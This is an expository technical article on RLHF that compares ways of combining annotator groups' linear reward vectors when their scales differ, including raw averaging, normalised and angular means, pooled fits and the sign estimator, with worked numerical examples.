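# Combining the preferences of annotator groups whose reward scales differ: averaging directions or averaging reward parameters

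## Reward vectors, their directions and their lengths

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for fitting a language model to what people want from it. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Usually they fit one reward model to all the comparisons, which is called a pooled fit.

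This works as long as annotators want roughly the same things. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that when annotators disagree, the fit becomes a way of combining their preferences, with trade-offs that nobody has openly chosen. To describe those trade-offs, they restate an older theorem that a pooled fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, given unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

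One can also fit a separate reward model for each group of annotators and combine the models afterwards. If the models are linear, each is a vector of weights, and an obvious way to combine them is to average the vectors. But the vectors differ in length (norm), and a given length may well mean different things in different groups.

### From comparisons to a vector of weights

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. If r(x) is the score of response x, the probability that an annotator prefers x to y is

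P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give x a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only differences between scores. The model can also be read as describing a noisy annotator, who compares the two scores after a random error of fixed spread is added to each. Fitted scores are therefore measured in units of the annotator's own noise.

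A linear reward has the form r(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features of the response and the reward vector θ holds one weight per feature. A toy case might have two features: how much detail a response gives and how plainly it is worded. In a language model, φ(x) is typically the network's internal summary of the prompt and response, with 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues. The difference between the scores of two responses x and y is θ·(φ(x) − φ(y)), and θ can be fitted by ordinary logistic regression on these feature differences.

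Each person can have a different θ. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn a common set of features from many raters, freeze it, and then fit only the weights for each new user from a handful of that user's comparisons. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) also give each labeller a weight vector on a shared representation, and they limit the vector's length.

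*LoRe* (Bose et al., 2025) describes each user by weights on a small set of shared reward functions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which builds on the same Bradley–Terry set-up, points out that LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. A user who cares twice as much about everything therefore cannot have weights twice as large. So the architecture of some systems partly determines reward scale before any averaging.

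The same construction serves for groups. One collects the comparisons within each group and fits one θ per group on the shared features.

### What the direction fixes and what the length adds

A nonzero reward vector θ has a length and a direction. Its length ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Dividing θ by its length gives the preference direction, a point on the unit sphere (in the toy case, on a circle of radius one).

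The ranking of responses depends only on the direction of θ. Response x ranks above y exactly when θ·(φ(x) − φ(y)) is positive, and multiplying θ by a positive number c doesn't change the sign of this quantity. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies only rankings, so it uses vectors of length one throughout without loss of generality.

Predicted choices depend on the vector's length. If the features of two responses differ by one unit along the group's preference direction, a vector of length 1/3 predicts that the group picks the better response 58% of the time. The prediction is 73% for length 1 and 95% for length 3. All three vectors rank the two responses the same way. The predicted probability approaches 50% as the length shrinks towards zero and 100% as it grows.

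Length also affects the training of the language model. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, training multiplies the model's original probability of each response by exp(β·r), up to a normalising constant, where β is a strength setting that the developer chooses. Tripling θ therefore has the same effect as tripling β. With a single group, the developer can compensate by lowering β, but with several groups no setting of β removes the differences in length between their reward vectors.

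Direction also has a weakness, because it depends on the units of the features. Measuring detail in hundreds of words instead of words makes the weight on detail a hundred times larger in every group's vector. No group's ranking changes, but the angles between the groups' vectors do. Comparing directions therefore requires a fixed set of features in fixed units.

### Scales that cannot be compared

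The length of a vector fitted to a group's choices depends jointly on how strongly the members care, how consistently each of them answers, and how much they agree with one another. If annotators give numerical ratings instead of choosing between two responses, the length also depends on how they use the rating scale. Two groups can therefore have vectors of different lengths even when both have equally much at stake.

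The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states the problem exactly for welfare functions. Suppose person i has a welfare function W_i. If welfare is cardinal but not comparable between people, replacing each W_i with a_i·W_i + b_i preserves all the information, even when the positive constant a_i differs from person to person. If there is a common unit, a_i must be the same for everyone. Summing welfare across people makes sense only with a common unit, because otherwise the sum depends on arbitrary choices of a_i.

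The constants b_i do not affect the reward vectors, because only score differences count, and changing a_i changes only a vector's length. Calling the scales of groups A and B incomparable therefore means claiming that tripling B's vector while leaving A's alone would change no fact about the two groups. A rule consistent with this claim must return the same collective ranking before and after the tripling. Any rule that uses only the preference directions does this, but averaging the raw vectors generally does not.

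Comparability can also be assumed explicitly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold b and then chooses. With a utility difference v between the options, the probability of choosing the better one is σ(2bv). Only the product of b and v affects the choices, so doubling the threshold and halving the utility difference leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The paper assumes that all labellers share one threshold, which makes lengths comparable, and notes that this amounts to a common temperature (noise level) in the Bradley–Terry model.

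*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) treats utilities as comparable when they can be expressed in a common unit. It finds that the most widely studied ways of aggregating preferences over risky prospects are all plain sums with different implicit units. On this view, scaling every group's vector to length one is itself a choice of unit.

### How often two vectors agree

Comparing rules requires a measure of how well a collective vector serves a group. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) use agreement, the probability that two vectors rank a random pair of items the same way. Their formula for agreement depends only on the angle between the vectors.

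Let d = φ(x) − φ(y) be the feature difference of a random pair. A vector θ₁ ranks x first when θ₁·d is positive, which means that d lies on θ₁'s side of the line through the origin perpendicular to θ₁. This line and the corresponding line for a second vector θ₂ cut the plane into four wedges. θ₁ and θ₂ rank the pair in opposite orders when d lies in either of two opposite wedges, each of which has angle γ, the angle between θ₁ and θ₂.

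Now assume that the items come from a spherically symmetric distribution, one that looks the same after any rotation about its centre. Then d is equally likely to point in any direction, and it falls into a given wedge of opening γ with probability γ/360°. There are two such wedges, hence

agreement = 1 − γ/180°.

Two vectors with the same direction order every pair the same way, perpendicular vectors agree on half the pairs, and opposite vectors agree on none. The argument also holds with more than two features, because only the part of d that lies in the plane of the two vectors affects either ranking, and that part is also equally likely to point in any direction in the plane. Baharav and colleagues extend the result from single pairs to rankings of any number of items, where the formula gives the expected share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

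The symmetry assumption is strong. Baharav and colleagues call it natural in many settings and give percentiles of independent features as an example, but the example does not quite fit, because such percentiles are spread evenly over a cube, which does not look the same from every direction. There is also no general reason to expect the internal features of a language model to be symmetric. Without symmetry, the angle is only an approximate guide to agreement.

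### Two groups, three lengths

Suppose group A makes up 60% of the annotators and cares only about detail. Its reward vector points at 0° and has length 1. Group B, the other 40%, likes plain wording and mildly dislikes detail, and its vector points at 120°. Because the vectors are 120° apart, the two groups rank only a third of all pairs of responses the same way. If B's direction stays fixed, B ranks responses the same way whether its vector has length 1/3, 1 or 3.

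The raw average is the population-weighted mean of the two vectors. If B's vector has length L, the raw average is (0.6 − 0.2L, 0.35L), which points at about 12°, 41° or 90° when L is 1/3, 1 or 3. The normalised mean scales both vectors to length one, takes their weighted average, and rescales the result to length one, so it points at about 41° whatever L is. The angular mean is the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the two vectors. For two groups, its angle from A's vector is B's share of the angle between the vectors, here 40% of 120°, or 48°.

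| Rule | Length of B's vector | Direction of the result | Agreement with A (60%) | Agreement with B (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 1/3 | 12° | 93% | 40% |
| Raw average | 1 | 41° | 77% | 56% |
| Raw average | 3 | 90° | 50% | 83% |
| Normalised mean | any | 41° | 77% | 56% |
| Angular mean | any | 48° | 73% | 60% |

The two agreements add up to 133% in every row, apart from rounding, because each result lies on the arc between the two groups' directions. Any gain in agreement for one group is therefore an equal loss for the other. When B's vector has length 3, the majority agrees with the collective ranking no more often than chance. Between the shortest and longest versions of B's vector, the raw average turns through 78°, which reverses the order of 43% of all pairs even though neither group's own ranking changes.

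The normalised mean and the angular mean, which both ignore length, are only 7° apart and rank about 4% of pairs differently. They differ, for example, when response x has one more unit of detail and one less unit of plainness than response y. Group A prefers x and group B prefers y. The normalised mean ranks x first, while the angular mean ranks y first. The raw average ranks x first when B's vector has length 1/3, narrowly ranks x first at length 1, and ranks y first at length 3.

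### Four ways to proceed

Averaging the vectors with their lengths kept gives the population-average preference vector that Echenique and colleagues set out to estimate. The vectors can also be brought to a common scale before averaging. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's vector to length one and takes the arithmetic mean. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, known in geometry as the Fréchet mean on the sphere, which uses the angles between directions instead of adding the vectors. The remaining option is to leave the vectors unmerged and either let the groups' models vote on each set of responses or keep a separate reward model for each cluster of users, as Park and colleagues do in one of their methods.

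## Averaging reward vectors with their lengths kept

The raw average of the groups' reward vectors is θ̄ = Σ p_g θ_g, where p_g is group g's share of the population. Because the rewards are linear, a response's score under θ̄ is the average of the groups' scores for it. Averaging the vectors therefore amounts to adding up everybody's reward, as a utilitarian adds up everybody's welfare.

### Why add rewards at all

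The best-known argument for adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person ranks lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) by expected utility, and that the social ranking also follows expected utility. Suppose also that the social ranking ranks two lotteries equally whenever every person does. Then the social utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant. If the social ranking must also treat people symmetrically, the weights are equal.

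When rewards are linear, a similar argument works without lotteries. Any collective vector can be split into a weighted sum of the groups' vectors and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. If the remainder is not zero, every group is indifferent between two responses whose features differ only along it, but the collective vector ranks one above the other. Ruling out such cases means the collective vector must be a weighted sum of the groups' vectors. If the collective ranking must also never contradict a unanimous preference, the weights cannot be negative.

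Neither argument determines the size of the weights. If group A's vector points at 0° and group B's at 120°, unanimity permits every direction between them. This range includes the normalised mean, the angular mean and the raw average, whatever the length of B's vector. Harsanyi's symmetry condition gives equal weights only once someone has chosen a common unit of utility. His utilities also describe how people trade off risks, whereas a reward vector comes from choices between definite responses. Its length depends on how decisive those choices are.

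Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a different argument for averaging. They ask what combined reward a developer can use to train a single language model for several types of user. Adding a constant to a type's reward doesn't change that type's choices, so a usable rule should rank the responses the same way whatever these constants are. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak regularity conditions, any such rule that computes a response's combined reward from the types' rewards for that response must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

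Maximising the lower of two rewards, or their product, can favour a different response after a constant is added to one type's rewards, even though this changes none of that type's choice probabilities. Suppose type A gives response x a reward of 2 and response y a reward of 5, while type B gives x 4 and y 3. Both rules pick y, by 3 to 2 on the lower reward and 15 to 8 on the product. If 10 is added to both of A's rewards, both rules pick x, by 4 to 3 and 48 to 45. The average puts y ahead by one point in both cases. Among the weighted sums, Shirali and colleagues choose the population average because any other would weigh people unequally and would need a strong justification.

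The result assumes comparable scales. All types share one choice function with one noise level, so the data determine each type's reward up to an added constant. If each type could have its own noise level, the data would determine each reward only up to an added constant and a positive multiple. A weighted sum over two types that disagree would then fail the same test, because rescaling one type's reward could reverse the order. Only weighted sums that follow a single type would pass. The normalised mean avoids this problem because it falls outside the theorem, which concerns rules that use only the rewards for the response in question. Dividing by a vector's length uses the type's rewards for all responses.

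The raw average also has the practical advantage that its ranking does not depend on the units of the features. If a developer starts counting detail in tens of words instead of single words, every group's weight on detail grows tenfold, and so does the average weight, so every score stays the same. The normalised mean's ranking does change, because the new units change the angles between the vectors. If B's vector has length 1 in the old units, the normalised mean moves from 41° to 73° (translated back into the old units), which reverses the order of 18% of pairs. The angular mean moves from 48° to 88°. The raw average keeps this advantage only if the fits do not penalise long vectors, because such a penalty depends on the units.

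### An average over 1.3 million people

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) averages reward vectors without rescaling them. Its data came from Moral Machine, a website that gives visitors 13 dilemmas per session. In each one, a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups of characters. Twenty-three features describe each outcome: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 character types (such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs), and how many characters there are in total. The data set held 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people.

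Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a weight vector to each person using the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a relative of Bradley–Terry with normally distributed noise, and gave everyone's noise the same spread. They then took the plain mean of the 1.3 million vectors. They wanted a single model for speed, because a car in an emergency cannot run a million models. Ideally, this model would reproduce the whole mixture of individual rankings, but the mixture has no convenient formula, so they matched the average of everyone's utilities instead. They proved that the mean vector gives the closest match for every possible outcome.

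To test the summary, they compared its choices with those of a Borda count over the individual models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, both methods picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two alternatives and 95.1% of the time with ten. So for this population of fitted models, the choice between averaging the vectors and counting Borda scores made little difference.

However, the test takes the individual vectors as given, and their lengths are doubtful. Each person made about 14 choices, fewer than the number of features. With so few choices, some vector usually reproduces all of them, and making that vector longer always makes the recorded choices more probable. The best fit then has infinite length, so the reported length depends on when the software stops or what penalty it applies. A mean of such vectors partly reflects these settings.

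Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models. In their simulations with ten features, fitted vectors led to the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. They suggest either assuming that individual vectors come from a common distribution, so that each person's model draws on everyone's answers, or asking more questions. In a project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

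### What a pooled fit computes instead

Once each group has its own reward vector, the raw average is simple to compute. Standard RLHF skips this step and fits a single reward vector to the pooled data. In *The Sign Estimator* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias show with two types of user that the pooled fit can even have the opposite sign from the raw average.

Suppose 70% of users mildly favour response x over response y, with a reward difference of 1, and the other 30% strongly prefer y, with a difference of −3. The average difference is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the raw average ranks y first. But a mild supporter chooses x 73% of the time and a strong opponent chooses it 5% of the time. Together they choose x in 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 52.6% of comparisons, so the pooled fit ranks x first, with a reward difference of 0.10. Stronger opposition would lower the raw average without limit,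 but x would still win 51.2% of comparisons even if the opponents never chose it.

The same compression occurs with vectors. When the feature differences between responses are Gaussian, one can calculate exactly how much each group counts. Let d be the feature difference of a random pair, with independent standard normal entries. With unlimited data, the pooled vector θ̂ solves

E[σ(θ̂·d) d] = Σ p_g E[σ(θ_g·d) d].

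This is the usual condition for a logistic regression. The average feature difference, weighted by the predicted choice probabilities, must equal the same average weighted by the true ones. A standard identity for Gaussian variables, Stein's lemma, turns each expectation into a multiple of the vector inside it:

E[σ(θ·d) d] = w(L) θ, where L = ‖θ‖, w(L) = E[σ′(LZ)] and Z is a standard normal variable.

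Here σ′ is the slope of the choice curve. It equals σ(1 − σ), which is also the variance of a yes-or-no choice made with probability σ. Substituting gives the result of Aouad and colleagues:

w(‖θ̂‖) θ̂ = Σ p_g w(‖θ_g‖) θ_g.

The pooled fit thus points along a weighted sum of the groups' vectors, where each group's weight is its population share times the average variance of its own choices. This variance is near its maximum of 1/4 for people who answer almost at random and close to zero for people who nearly always choose the response with the higher reward.

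A group's pull on the result is this weight times the length of its vector, c(L) = L·w(L). Numerical integration gives the following values.

| Length L | Weight w(L) | Contribution c(L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.243 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| towards infinity | towards 0 | towards 0.40 |

For short vectors the contribution is about L/4, so it grows in proportion to length, as in the raw average. For long vectors it levels off at 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, because a group that already always chooses the response it prefers can't choose it more often when its vector gets longer.

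According to the first preprint of the paper, the contribution of very confident users tends to zero. The weight w(L) does tend to zero, but the vector it multiplies grows at the same rate, so the contribution approaches 0.40, about five times that of a user whose vector has length 1/3. A summary published with the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 contains the weaker claim that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. The derivation supports this claim if the raw average is the right benchmark.

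Lengthening a group's vector from 1/3 to 3 multiplies its influence by 9 in the raw average and by about 4.2 in the pooled fit, but leaves it unchanged in the normalised mean. Because c(L) rises with length, but more slowly than length does, the pooled fit's direction for two groups always lies between those of the raw average and the normalised mean. The directions for group A (60%, length 1, at 0°) and group B (40%, at 120°) are as follows.

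| Length of B's vector | Raw average | Pooled fit | Normalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 12° | 15° | 41° |
| 1 | 41° | 41° | 41° |
| 3 | 90° | 65° | 41° |

In the last row, the pooled fit agrees with group A on 64% of pairs and with group B on 70%. The raw average would agree with group A on 50% and with group B on 83%.

The pooled fit falls somewhere between the raw average and the normalised mean, depending on the pairs that annotators see. If the feature differences have spread s instead of 1, the relevant quantity is s·L. The fit approaches the raw average when the paired responses are very similar, because every group's choices are then close to random. It approaches the normalised mean when the responses are very different, because every group then chooses decisively. A developer who changes how the system samples responses for comparison therefore also changes how the groups'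 preferences combine, probably without meaning to.

### Borda scores and the choice of alternatives

How pairs are sampled also matters for real features, which are not Gaussian, and for nonlinear reward models, because pooled fits are linked to Borda scores. A response's Borda score is an average over the alternatives it is compared with, so it depends on which alternatives the data contain. Building on work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, Shirali and colleagues extend this link to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

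In one of their examples, two equally common types rate three responses. Type A gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest equally, DPO also ranks the second above the first. If the third makes up 4%, DPO ranks the first above the second. This reversal persists even with infinitely many comparisons.

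The noise level also affects the ranking. When all three responses are equally common in the data, DPO ranks the first response above the second, contrary to the average. When Shirali and colleagues double the noise in everyone's choices, the order flips to match the average. This fits the Gaussian calculation, because doubling the noise halves every reward difference relative to the noise, and shorter vectors bring a pooled fit closer to the raw average.

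In another example, users rate summaries of different lengths. A third of them give a long summary a reward of 4 and a short one 0, another third do the opposite, and the rest give both 0. Everyone gives a medium summary 1. The average reward is 1.33 for short and for long summaries and 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score. Shirali and colleagues call this the promotion of mediocrity. Their criticism assumes that the first two groups care four times as much about their favourite length as about the medium one. Someone who doubted that might be happy with the medium summary.

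They find the same pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with no leaning, treating the four possible answers as the alternatives. The most negative answer had the highest average reward. The answer next to it had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. A moderate change in the sampling of alternatives removed it from first place.

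A pooled fit has the further difficulty that pooled preferences can form a cycle, which Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) analyse in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Suppose annotators as a whole prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each time by two to one. Matching a two-to-one preference takes a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would add up to about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. No reward function fits these data exactly, so the fitted one is a compromise. Dong and colleagues show that richer features can make the problem worse, because they let the model distinguish more responses and so expose more cycles. The raw average of separately fitted vectors avoids this problem, since each group's own preferences have a consistent order under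 the model and the average is another reward vector.

### Estimating the average when annotators are anonymous

Fitting a separate reward vector for each group requires knowing which group gave each answer. Shirali and colleagues show that without this knowledge, the average reward cannot in general be learned from comparisons, because different populations can produce identical pooled data. Researchers have proposed collecting more information from each annotator, and Echenique and colleagues use response times along with choices. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) find that users' hidden preferences can be learned from rankings of three or more responses, but not from choices between two.

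Direct methods like DPO do not work well even with a lot of information about annotators. If every annotator type labels every pair, Shirali and colleagues can construct a training loss that finds the best single model, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss that finds this model can use the other pairs. They therefore train separate reward models, which takes more resources but makes a raw average possible.

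Aouad and colleagues add an assumption about the population instead of adding data. Their method, the sign estimator, works on ordinary anonymous comparisons and changes only the training loss. Let Y be 1 if the annotator chooses the first response of a pair and 0 otherwise. The estimator looks for the vector θ of length one that minimises

−E[(2Y − 1) · sign(θ·d)].

A correctly predicted choice contributes −1 to this loss and a wrongly predicted one contributes +1, so the estimator returns the direction that correctly predicts the largest share of choices. The usual logistic loss also depends on how confident each prediction is, which produces the variance weights.

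The assumption is that individual vectors are spread symmetrically around their average θ̄, so the vectors θ̄ + ε and θ̄ − ε are equally common. If the average vector favours the first response in a pair by t = θ̄·d > 0, and e = ε·d, people with these two vectors choose the first response with probabilities σ(t + e) and σ(t − e). These probabilities add up to more than 1 whatever e is, because σ(t + e) > σ(e − t) = 1 − σ(t − e). Everyone can be matched in this way, so most choices on every pair agree with the average vector. No other direction can predict more choices, and none predicts as many if feature differences near zero occur in every direction. The estimator therefore recovers the direction of the raw average without estimating the length of anyone's vector.

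Aouad and colleagues construct a symmetric population for which a pooled fit misses the average reward vector. Half the users have the vector (2, −1) and half have (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0). The pooled fit gives the longer vector less weight. According to the formula for Gaussian features, the fit points 13° away from the average and ranks 7% of pairs differently. The sign estimator finds (1, 0) given enough data.

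Symmetry is hard to satisfy when the population consists of a few groups. If members are identical within each group, two groups satisfy it only if they are equally large. In the example with 70% mild supporters and 30% strong opponents, x wins most comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks x first and makes the same mistake as the pooled fit. It can also do worse. Suppose groups A and B make up 60% and 40% of the population, and their vectors are equally long and so long that members always choose the option their vector favors. A's choice is then the majority choice on every pair, so the sign estimator returns A's direction exactly, whereas the raw average points at 41°. The estimator finds the vector that best follows the majority of choices, and symmetry makes this vector coincide with the average.

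The sign estimator also needs a lot of data. The angle between its result and the true direction shrinks like n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many comparisons, against four times for ordinary logistic regression, whose error shrinks like n^(−1/2). But when the population is mixed, logistic regression converges on the wrong direction. The sign estimator's guarantee requires that the feature differences be bounded and well spread near zero, and that in every direction a fixed fraction of people lie close to the average, relative to the average's length. Methods that estimate the full distribution of individual vectors typically converge much more slowly, at rates that worsen as the number of features grows.

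Minimising the loss exactly is computationally intractable in general, because the sign function jumps at zero and is flat elsewhere. Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that they make steadily steeper during training. Using the logistic loss instead, as classification methods usually do, would reproduce the pooled fit.

### A test on simulated people

Comparing an estimate with the true average requires knowing everyone's vector, so Aouad and colleagues simulated a population. They selected 200 personas from a collection of about 2,500 "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. The earlier study that produced the collection found that language models given some of a person's answers could predict the rest with about 88% accuracy. Given a summary of each persona's answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that the person would prefer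 one response to the other in each of 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

The researchers then fitted a reward vector to each persona's probabilities, using 2,880 features from the final hidden layer of another language model, gpt-oss-20b. They treated the plain mean of the 200 vectors as the true vector to recover. They then generated anonymous choices from the 200 vectors and fitted both a standard pooled model and the sign estimator to those choices.

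With 200,000 comparisons, the pooled fit pointed 63° away from the true mean and the sign estimator 41° away. The pooled fit ranked about 12–13% of the pairs differently from the true mean (the paper's figures vary), and the sign estimator about 8%. The sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas. Scaling up the variance of the personas' vectors twelvefold raised the disagreement to 18% for the pooled fit and 11% for the sign estimator. A method that sorts users into hidden clusters and fits one reward model per cluster beat the pooled fit with two clusters, but did worse than it with three or five. The sign estimator beat the clustering method in every case, even without using information about which answers came from the same user.

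These errors reverse far fewer pairs than the agreement formula predicts. If feature differences were equally likely in all directions, an error of 63° would reverse 35% of pairs and one of 41° would reverse 23%. The actual rates are about a third of these. A language model's internal features are evidently far from symmetric, so two reward vectors can be separated by a large angle without often disagreeing about real responses.

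The experiment is good evidence that a pooled fit misses the raw average by a noticeable margin even when preferences differ only moderately. Two randomly chosen personas differed by 10 percentage points on average in how likely they were to prefer a given response. The population also did not meet the symmetry assumption, so the sign estimator tolerates some departure from it. But one language model played all 200 people, and real annotators may differ more or in less regular ways. The ICML summary also reports better predictions on real human-feedback data. This supports the method as a predictor, which is what its loss trains it to be, but it doesn't show whether the method recovers the average vector, because that vector is unknown for real people.

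The target is the mean of the 200 fitted vectors, with their lengths kept. A persona for which GPT-4o-mini gave probabilities near 0 or 1 has a longer vector, and so more weight in the mean, than one with probabilities near one half. The experiment measures how closely each method approaches this mean, on the untested assumption that more decisive personas should have more weight.

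## Putting groups on a common scale before averaging

In the raw average, a group with a longer reward vector has more influence. A developer who doubts that lengths are comparable between groups can divide each vector by a measure of its size before averaging:

θ* = Σ p_g θ_g / N(θ_g).

N can be any measure that doubles when the vector doubles, so that length cancels out. Two groups with equal shares of the population then have equal influence, as measured by N.

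Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish three reasons for normalizing preferences. We may believe that different people's preferences are equally strong overall. We may believe that they differ in strength, but think it unfair to let one person with enormously strong preferences decide everything. Or there may be no fact about how the strengths compare, although a decision still requires a common scale. The last reason fits reward vectors best. If nothing in the data shows whether a unit of group A's reward is worth more than a unit of group B's, there is no reason to favour either group, so equal influence is the natural default.

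The article is mainly about moral uncertainty, where a person unsure which moral theory is right wants to weigh the theories against each other. It considers the objection that one can be unfair to people but not to theories. This objection is weak when the preferences belong to annotators, who are people. The harder problem is that equal influence has several meanings, depending on N.

### Length, standard deviation and range

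The simplest choice is the Euclidean length, N(θ) = ‖θ‖, which gives the normalised mean. The other common choices use the scores that a group's reward gives to an agreed set of responses. If C is the covariance matrix of the features over this set, the standard deviation of the scores is

N(θ) = √(θ′Cθ).

The range is the gap between the group's best and worst response in the set:

N(θ) = max θ·φ(x) − min θ·φ(x).

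For a language model, the standard deviation should measure variation among responses to the same prompt. A group's reward may give every answer to a cooking question a higher score than every answer to a legal question, but this doesn't affect how the group ranks the answers to either question.

Dividing by length and dividing by standard deviation give the same result for every possible set of groups only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. This is because the results always match only if θ′Cθ is a fixed multiple c of ‖θ‖². When θ has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0, θ′Cθ is the variance of that feature, so each feature must have variance c. When θ has two weights of 1 and the rest are 0, θ′Cθ is 2c plus twice the covariance of the two features. It must equal 2c, so the covariance must be zero. The same holds for feature differences, whose covariance matrix is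 2C if the two responses are independent draws.

In the two-group example with equally long vectors, A (60%) has the vector (1, 0) and B (40%) has (−0.50, 0.87). The table gives the direction of the average for different choices of N.

| Divisor | Set of responses | B's divisor relative to A's | Direction of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | any | 1 | 41° |
| Standard deviation | uncorrelated features, equal variances | 1 | 41° |
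| Standard deviation | correlation −0.5, equal variances | 1.20 | 34° |
| Standard deviation | correlation +0.5, equal variances | 0.75 | 54° |
| Range | features spread evenly and independently from 0 to 1 | 1.37 | 29° |

When detail and plain wording have a correlation of −0.5, detailed responses tend to be less plainly worded. B dislikes both of these traits and likes responses that are short and plain, so its scores are widely spread, and dividing them by their standard deviation reduces B's influence. When the correlation is +0.5, B's two preferences tend to cancel, so its scores are less spread out and its influence grows.

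### What a change of units does

The comparison with the raw average showed that counting detail in larger units turns the normalised mean towards group B. Changing the units of plainness can turn it towards A. Suppose a developer replaces a ten-point plainness scale with a five-point one, so that every plainness value halves and every group's weight on plainness doubles. A's vector is still (1, 0), but B's becomes (−0.50, 1.73), with a length of 1.80. The normalised mean then points at 38° in the new units, or 21° once its weight on plainness is halved to convert it back to the old units. After the same conversion, the angular mean points at 25° instead of its original 48°, while the raw average stays at 41°.

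If the original features are spherically symmetric, A's agreement with the normalised mean rises from 77% to 88% and B's falls from 56% to 45%. The new units lengthen B's vector because B cares about plainness, and dividing by 1.80 leaves B with 55% of its earlier weight, while A does not care about plainness and so keeps its full weight. A developer could put the normalised mean anywhere between 0° and 74° by choosing the units of the two features.

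This is a serious objection to dividing by length, because the internal features of a language model have no natural units. Doubling a feature and halving the weights that multiply it in the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged.

The usual fix is to whiten the features, which means transforming them to be uncorrelated with variance 1. The whitened features are C^(−1/2)φ(x), and a group's reward vector becomes C^(1/2)θ, which gives every response the same score as before. The length of this new vector is √(θ′Cθ), the standard deviation of the group's scores, so dividing by length after whitening is the same as dividing by the standard deviation. The units of the features no longer matter, because they do not affect the scores.

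A developer who wants the average can get it without whitening anything, by scoring a sample of responses with each group's reward model and dividing each model by the standard deviation of its scores. This avoids computing C^(−1/2), which is unreliable with thousands of features because it greatly magnifies combinations of features that hardly vary in the sample.

Whitening also makes the cosine of the angle between two groups' vectors equal to the correlation between their scores. If the features are jointly Gaussian, whitening makes them spherically symmetric, so the agreement formula holds exactly for the whitened angle. When detail and plainness have a correlation of −0.5, the scores of A and B have a correlation of −0.78, the whitened angle is 141°, and the groups agree on 22% of pairs. When the correlation between the features is +0.5, the whitened angle is 95° and the groups agree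 on 47% of pairs. The unwhitened angle is 120° in both cases.

Whitening removes the dependence on units, but the result then depends on which responses are used to compute C. These could come from the current model, from people, or from a particular mix of prompts, and each choice can give a different C. In the table, changing the correlation between two features moves the average by 20°. If the sampled responses hardly vary in a feature that one group cares about, that group's standard deviation is small, and dividing by it increases the group's influence. Sampling from a model that already writes plainly would therefore give more influence to groups who care mostly about plainness.

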